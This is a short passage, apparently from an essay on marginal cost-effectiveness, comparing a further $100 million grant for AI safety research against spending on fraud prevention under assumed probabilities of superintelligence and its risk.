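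These thresholds apply to the next $100 million, not the whole budget. The best projects of each kind get funded first, so a government that has already funded the most promising safety research may do more good by spending its next grant on fighting fraud, and vice versa. Someone who accepts only a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives, and a 5% risk if it does, would need the research to remove about 1/1,650 of the risk, which is a lot to expect from $100 million.
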